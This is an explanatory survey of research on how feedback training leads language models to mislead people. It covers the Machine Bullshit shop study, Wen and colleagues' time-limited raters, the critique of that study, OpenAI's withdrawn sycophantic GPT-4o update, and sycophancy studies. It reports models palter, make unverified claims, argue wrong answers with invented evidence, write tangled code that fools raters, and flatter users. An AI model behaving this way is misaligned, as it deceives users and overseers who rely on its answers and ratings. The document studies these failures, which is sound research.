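In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues looked more closely at the language of these trained models. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for the truth. They controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, then recorded how often it said that the product had the feature the customer wanted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

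| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Results for Llama-2-7B were similar. To test whether the models had become confused about the products, the team also asked them multiple-choice questions about whether each product had the feature. After RLHF, the models' claims to customers matched these answers much less closely. The team concludes that the models had mostly kept track of the truth but stopped reporting it. This evidence is indirect because it treats the probability a model gives to the first word of an answer as the model's belief, which the team lists as a limitation.

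After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating of 5 from the evaluator, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language became more common as well. The table shows the increases in the shop and on two other sets of prompts, one with 100 different assistant roles and one about politics:

| Kind of language | What it means | Shop | Assistant roles | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
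| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The increases outside the shop are much smaller, but they are notable because the models had trained only on giving advice to customers.

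One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter and asked for the cheapest. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B named the two products that had the filter and recommended the cheaper one, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 product that "may meet your requirement". The table didn't specify that product's filter, and the assistant didn't mention that the $302 one definitely had a HEPA filter. Paltering of this sort also became more harmful. In a regression that held the other three kinds constant, paltering lowered the customer's utility by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after, on a scale from −1 to 1. The harm from unverified claims stayed about the same.

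A language model, o3-mini, labeled the answers that contained each kind of misleading language. The team compared its labels with the judgments of 1,200 people on 30 scenarios. The people hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of people agreed. In a further study, 300 people read the model's reasoning first and accepted 89% to 96% of its labels, but the reasoning probably influenced their answers.

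Those 30 scenarios came from the set with 100 assistant roles, so people didn't check the labels behind the large increases in the shop. The figures on false claims about products are more reliable. A model interpreted the assistant's answers there too, but judging whether an answer says a television has 8K resolution is less subjective than judging whether it contains weasel words. Whether the claim was justified can then be checked against the product table.

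These results resemble deceptive inflation because ratings rose while the customers who gave them were increasingly mistaken about what they had bought. The results don't show that the models had reached the theorem's optimum, and nobody looked for overjustification.

### Ratings after the outcome

To keep customers from rating the assistant too early, *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) has them rate it only after they have decided what to buy and learned how the purchase turned out. Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcomes.

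The simulation can help even if it makes mistakes. An assistant that exaggerates a product's features raises the customer's expectations, which raises any rating the customer gives straight away. But as long as the simulator doesn't read the conversation, the exaggeration can't change the simulated outcome of buying that product, so the assistant no longer gains by raising false hopes.

In the shop, models trained on these later ratings gave better advice as training went on, and true utility rose above zero. Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Half talked to a version trained on immediate ratings, and half to one trained on ratings given after the outcome. Everyone rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

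| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have no reason to choose the better assistant. The gap of 0.05 is far too small to distinguish from chance with about 100 people in each group. So the study shows that people couldn't tell the misleading assistant from the honest one until they had seen what they bought, not that they preferred the misleading one. First impressions had no significant correlation with true utility among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, but they did among people who used the other assistant.

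Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, although both versions were trained only on shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on average, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the version trained on later ratings 0.50. The differences in sycophancy were smaller but went in the same direction.

Later ratings still left 23% regret, and the shop was an easy case because the customer had one stated requirement and the outcome showed at once whether the product met it. Someone who follows bad medical advice and recovers anyway may still rate the adviser highly in hindsight. Liang and colleagues expect that advice with consequences over many stages will need more elaborate simulations. The shop simulation could also draw on a complete table of the products' features. Without one, simulated outcomes would be partly guesswork, and consistent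 errors in them would mislead every rater who trusts them.

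## Wrong answers that time-limited raters approve

Unlike the customers in the simulated shop, who couldn't see the product table, raters can have all the evidence but too little time to use it. Wen and colleagues studied this case using tasks with known correct answers, so they could measure a model's quality separately from raters' judgments of it.

### Two tasks with known answers

One task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined each correct answer. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one for each question, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

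Both models had 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B first imitated 531 examples of answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B imitated 2,148 sample programs. The team then trained them by reinforcement learning in three setups:

- *Questions, task-specific reward.* The reward model had learned from 8,525 human judgements of whether an answer and its argument were right. The people who made them had no time limit.
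- *Questions, general reward.* The reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena.
- *Programs.* There was no reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, meaning the ones that the starting model's programs passed most often.

The programming reward was a substitute for raters. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the team rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. This reward's correlation with raters' later verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

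The team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to questions, and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students to judge the programs. It had started with 45 and 20 people respectively and dropped those who did badly in a training round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Raters had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

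### Where the extra approval came from

Raters judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions or problems per setup. Correctness barely changed in any of them.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
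| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judged to be right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, raters approved 58.5% of these wrong outputs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

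We can estimate from the table how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Suppose that correctness stays level. Each additional wrong output that raters approve then adds one approval and one error, while each additional correct output they approve adds one approval and removes one error. Adding the two changes together leaves only the wrong outputs, counted twice:

$$\Delta(\text{wrong and approved}) = \frac{\Delta\,\text{approval} + \Delta\,\text{errors}}{2}$$

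For programs this gives $(14.3 + 14.4)/2$, or about 14.3 points, so essentially all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. For questions, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward they account for 10.8 points, more than the total increase of 6.0, so raters must also have approved fewer correct answers than before. These estimates would fall by half a point for each point that correctness rose.

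The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten raters and the increase was barely significant (p = 0.049). Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions before and after training, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

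Wrong outputs were harder to catch after training. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they argued consistently for one side, using invented or selectively quoted evidence that looked relevant. Wrong programs had fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first and were more tangled, so raters relied more on running tests. Some of these programs passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, although those tests were not used in training.

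Raters approved these outputs, unlike the overoptimised summaries of Reddit posts, and a developer who spot-checked a few might have approved them too. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs automatically, using a small classifier on the model's internal activations. A similar classifier had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared, but theirs did little better than chance. This may be because a model trained to insert flaws on cue has to represent when to do so, whereas the activations of a small model that fails at a hard problem may contain no sign that its program is wrong.

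### Rewarding correctness instead

Reinforcement learning might make outputs more convincing regardless of what it rewards. To test this, Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded true correctness, using the answer key for questions and all the tests for programs. They had raters judge the results on 160 of the 250 items.

In the control, correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards. The main runs, by contrast, raised approval but not correctness. A developer who chose between the models by approval would therefore have picked the ones that had learned less about the task.

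The comparison is cleaner for programs, because the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. When the reward used the full set of tests, raters also became more confident and better calibrated. For questions, the control rewarded only the choice of answer, not the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often chose "not sure". Choosing "not sure" counted as withholding approval, which kept the false positive rate down even when the rater hadn't spotted an error.

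### A reward model that never saw the passage

The time limits applied only to the raters who tested the finished models. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and no one rated the programs used in training. The experiment therefore shows that hurried raters miss these errors, but not that hurried labels cause them. Only the general reward came from comparisons, so only that setup is RLHF from rankings in the usual sense.

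Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran that setup and found serious problems with it. Using the original code, they reproduced the basic pattern of rising reward and somewhat falling accuracy. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions.

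Chandna and colleagues traced this to information missing from the models' inputs. Neither reward model received the passage, only the question, the options and the model's answer, so neither could tell a real quotation from an invented one. The policy received a passage cut to fit a limit of 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to settle the answer. A policy without that information can seldom work out which answer is right, but it can still learn to argue more persuasively.

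They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they used Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the policy reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations appeared in the passage. Accuracy and reward now both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72% (an appendix gives 36% to 70%).

This is strong evidence that the original result on questions depends on the setup, but the cause is less clear than Chandna and colleagues suggest. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts had already changed the pattern. They also define the problem as accuracy falling while the reward rises, whereas Wen and colleagues'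 finding requires only that accuracy stay flat while approval rises. The run without the text doesn't rule that out.

Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge their models, so we don't know whether the corrected policy's remaining wrong answers would fool anyone. Reward models are an unreliable guide to what would fool people, because *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that these models favour vague and jargon-filled answers more than people do.

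The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that many companies have to shorten texts because they lack the computing power of the largest developers. They maintain that the deception was unintended, since they never rewarded or demonstrated it. They describe the study as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it.

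The first argument has some force, because many raters do judge arguments without checking them. But even the hurried raters in this study could search the passage for three minutes, while a reward model that never sees the passage can't check answers against it. The reply also fits poorly with the paper, which presents its training as standard practice and contrasts it with studies that use rewards designed to be exploited. A commenter on the forum makes the same objection and notes that later papers cite the result as a natural example. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions the missing text. A table in the paper's appendix does show that the task-specific reward model's inputs exclude the passage, but not that the policy saw only a shortened version.

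The programming result has held up better so far. Chandna and colleagues found that training cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They didn't test a corrected version, and they write in the forum post that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. But the reward was based on two simple tests, so the result is weak evidence of how a model trained on rankings of programs would behave.

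Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. They question how strong the incentive is when developers train on labels from hired raters. The simulated shop is useful evidence on this question, because the models that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings misled customers even though they could read the product table and didn't have to guess. But those ratings came from a language model, not hired raters.

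### How much another minute helps

Reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute takes roughly a quarter of an hour. Three minutes is enough to search it for key words and read a few paragraphs. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, but Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) did in an earlier study of QuALITY questions, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. People chose between a correct and an incorrect answer with 90 seconds to consult the passage. In pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy was almost the same, and slightly lower at 120 than at 90.

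Time still matters, since readers with unlimited time established the correct answers. But a minute more or less probably makes little difference when nobody can read the passage. In the main study, most people answered before the timer ran out, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

Parrish and colleagues found that judges were most accurate when they saw short quotations from the passage and least accurate with the passage alone. Human writers had chosen up to three quotations to support each answer, and judges could click on a quotation to find it in the text. Adding a written argument for each answer did not improve accuracy further. The quotations for the wrong answer were also genuine, so this kind of help depends on a person or program checking that quotations are real. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had to do that themselves within their three minutes.

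Longer limits don't necessarily give raters time to read everything, because the documents can be longer too. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating legal work, raters are asked to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, even if they feel they need more time for a precise answer. Some of the documents run to over 100 pages, and raters may skim or search them. When comparing two answers, raters have to pick one even if the choice feels like a coin toss. Legal knowledge helps them decide where to look, but they can still miss an error on a page they never open.

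### Correct solutions that are hard to check

Even where there is an answer key, rewarding correctness can make solutions harder for raters to judge, though the control run might suggest otherwise. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used stronger models, from the GPT-4 family. They trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The model got many more problems right, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the starting model. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

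Wen and colleagues' raters became better calibrated when the model writing the programs was trained on correctness. However, they could run a program without following its logic. A written solution has to be read, and a reward for correct answers does not encourage the model to write clearly.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore added a reward for solutions that a much smaller model could check:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
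2. They trained the large model in two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They added the new solutions to the training data, trained a fresh verifier on them and repeated the process.

By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model, and far more of the solutions were correct. Accuracy was still lower than when the team rewarded correctness alone, a gap they call a "legibility tax". The wrong solutions also became subtler, and contractors seemed to catch fewer of them in later rounds, although that finding comes from a pilot the team considers potentially flawed.

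The training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable, and with one as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The method also needs correct answers to train on, which are missing for many tasks where developers rely on raters.

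## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job or how to handle a quarrel, have no answer key, but developers can at least find out whether the user liked the reply. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' approval to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic.

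OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was longer. It reported that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

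### Thumbs are ratings

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. To use the feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

A thumb is a rating of one reply, with no alternative beside it. The accounts don't explain how OpenAI turned thumbs into a reward, but a simple way is to train a model to predict them:

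$$P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(s(x,y)\big)$$

With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a score of zero means that approval and disapproval are equally likely, whereas Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. But these ratings also reflect the user's mood, the topic and what prompted the user to rate the reply at all. Comparisons remove much of this influence because the same person judges two replies to the same prompt.

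Ratings and comparisons both depend on what the rater knows. ChatGPT's users know their own requests, so they don't have to guess what was meant, as InstructGPT's contractors did. But a user may still approve of an answer that doesn't serve her. Suppose she asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister. She can tell that "yes" is pleasant to read, but she may not know how her sister would describe the quarrel. She may never get a result as clear as the one customers in the simulated shop got when they eventually learned whether their television had 8K resolution.

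### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk.

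Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to please users should do well on such a test, as the 2019 summariser did with its raters.

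OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

### How far the thumbs were to blame

Each change in the update had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment. It adds that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift.

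A small calculation shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 above a flattering one, and users' feedback scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If $w$ is the share of the total reward that comes from feedback, the honest reply leads by

$$0.3\,(1-w) - 0.5\,w = 0.3 - 0.8\,w$$

At $w = 0.25$, the flattering reply trails by 0.10. Raising $w$ to 0.35 still leaves it behind by 0.02, so the change looks safe. A second increase of the same size, to 0.45, puts it ahead by 0.06. These numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's description of scales that tipped.

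OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would be needed to isolate their effect. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement. With no retraining, such agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Information about the user can therefore make a model more sycophantic without any new reward signal.

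In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy. The company doesn't identify the primary signal. If that signal came partly from hired raters' comparisons, then those comparisons had helped restrain the sycophancy that users' thumbs-up ratings encouraged.

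### What earlier preference data rewarded

Well before the update, researchers had suspected that human feedback encourages sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

To see whether preference data encouraged sycophancy, the team took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data published by Bai and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points,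 and the crowdworkers also tended to favor truthful replies.

The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score possible replies. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates its bias toward agreement, because the plain corrections gave no reasons. The model usually scored corrections that explained the error above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

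Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves, so they had no pride at stake. A user who does hold it might be more easily pleased by a sycophantic reply. On the other hand, the sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues had used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts.

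Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. The model was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed.

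The reward model picked less sycophantic replies when the conversations it scored began with a request for truthful answers. Without that request, it still reduced sycophancy when choosing among replies from a model told to be sycophantic. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies it chose from sets of 4,096 were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

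### When agreement is the right answer

These results don't show how often the preferred reply was agreeable because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate these cases by having a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

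| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' data | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter because raters generally like agreement. Much of the raters' preference for agreement is a preference for replies that agree with users who are right.

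The Chatbot Arena figures are less reassuring. Of the three sets, they are the closest to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because real users judged replies to their own prompts. These users preferred agreement more strongly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter than when they were right about a fact. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. The sites differ in their prompts, models and instructions as well as their raters, so the table can't show that judging one's own conversation causes this pattern.

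Training can also amplify a weak preference, as with the beach summaries. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap in log odds of about 0.36. If a reward model attributed the whole gap to agreement itself, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the more agreeable reply by about 37. A good reward model would attribute much of the gap to validity instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on these labels, so their study doesn't show which would happen.

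Without a user profile, the 14 current models tested, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.18% to 47.88% of the test messages. These messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. A model trained on human preferences can evidently still have a low rate, but developers now combine this training with so many other methods that it's impossible to tell from the scores which of them helped.

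### What people like and what it does to them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice, where a reply can flatter without stating anything false. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, chosen because readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them, while the human rate was zero because of how the posts were chosen.

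In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming version felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". In a related experiment with invented conflicts, people who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a human, but were influenced just as much.

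The other chatbot disapproved of the user, so we can't tell whether people liked the affirmation or disliked the criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking a side. They had 500 people hold short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was the first choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

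They also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal dilemmas with one of the three versions or used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic version became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social lives, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They didn't spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The effects are small, and the study used topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

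In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

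Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted presumably approved of them at the time, but later came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me". The team can't tell how common this is, because most users never report what happened next.

### Who can overrule a thumbs-up

These regrets show the difference between momentary approval, which a thumbs-up records, and considered preference, which is what someone would endorse after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. This problem differs from the unstable choices of raters who may have no preference at all, because a user can approve of flattery every time and still wish, on reflection, that she had heard something else.

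But the idea of a considered preference is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes what users choose can claim that they would choose differently if they thought harder. People sometimes have good reason to want support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' posts about ChatGPT and found that some valued its validation as an accessible form of therapy. Others lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work was based on flattery. Sharma, McCain and colleagues allow that the higher approval in their data could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, in which case thumbs ratings would record what people really want.

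What the user has approved determines who may overrule her. If she approves a false claim, anyone with better evidence can correct it, as with the wrong answers that hurried raters accepted. In Coyne's terms, she has authority over whether the tone should be warm or blunt, but her rating is only evidence about whether the advice is good. The quarrel with the sister is harder because the advice also affects someone who doesn't rate it. Outsiders can speak for that person, but they bring their own norms, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit verdicts and American participants reflect a particular culture.

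In its first account, OpenAI suggests giving users more control, reasoning that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. That would respect differences in taste, but the experiment with three chatbots suggests that many people would choose the sycophantic one. The participants chose without being told how the versions differed or what the effects might be. Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing whether such information changes what people choose.

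A user's later judgement has a better claim than an outsider's to overrule her first reaction. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a step in that direction, but the result depends on what it asks users. In the three-week study, participants kept finding the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it, so a survey about the chatbot would have favoured that version throughout. The downside appeared only when the researchers asked participants about the other people in their lives.

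## Written principles, rubrics and automatic checks in place of human rankings

Human judgments can mislead training when users are flattered, or when raters are hurried or haven't read the book. Developers can have a language model or a program judge outputs instead, but people still have to define what a good output is and notice when the model or program rewards something else.

### A model that ranks by written principles

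*Constitutional AI* replaced human comparisons of harmfulness with 16 written principles. Training had two stages:

1. A model trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its reply according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times per prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies.
2. That model wrote two replies to each prompt. Another model read both, along with a principle such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label.

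This produced 182,831 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

In one version, the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, and the probabilities it gave were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, while a 99% label corresponds to a gap of about 4.6. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme replies.

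In 8,135 comparisons across 24 versions of the models, crowdworkers judged those trained on principles significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels. But the two kinds of model had learned from different instructions. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier study, whose instructions had favoured evasive replies. In the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless. Human labels collected under the new instruction might have narrowed the gap.

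The method's main practical advantage is that a developer who changes her mind about evasiveness can rewrite a principle and have the model label everything again, instead of replacing tens of thousands of outdated human labels. But the researchers still had to read the model's replies to discover that, when trained for too long, it began telling people who sent hostile prompts that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

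With this method, the people who write the principles have to know what is wanted. Outsiders can read 16 principles and object to them, which they can't do with 100,000 labels. The researchers admit they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and say a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

### Model labels for summaries

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels on the same Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. PaLM 2, a Google language model, read a post and two summaries, wrote out its reasoning and then chose one summary. The order of the summaries influenced its choice, so the team had it judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

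People preferred the policy trained on model labels to a supervised fine-tuned model 71% of the time, and they preferred a policy trained on human labels to that model 73% of the time. When people compared the two policies directly, they chose each half the time. Lee and colleagues estimate that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The model's labels matched human labels 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported, but the 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. Those pairs are easier, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judged as well as a trained rater.

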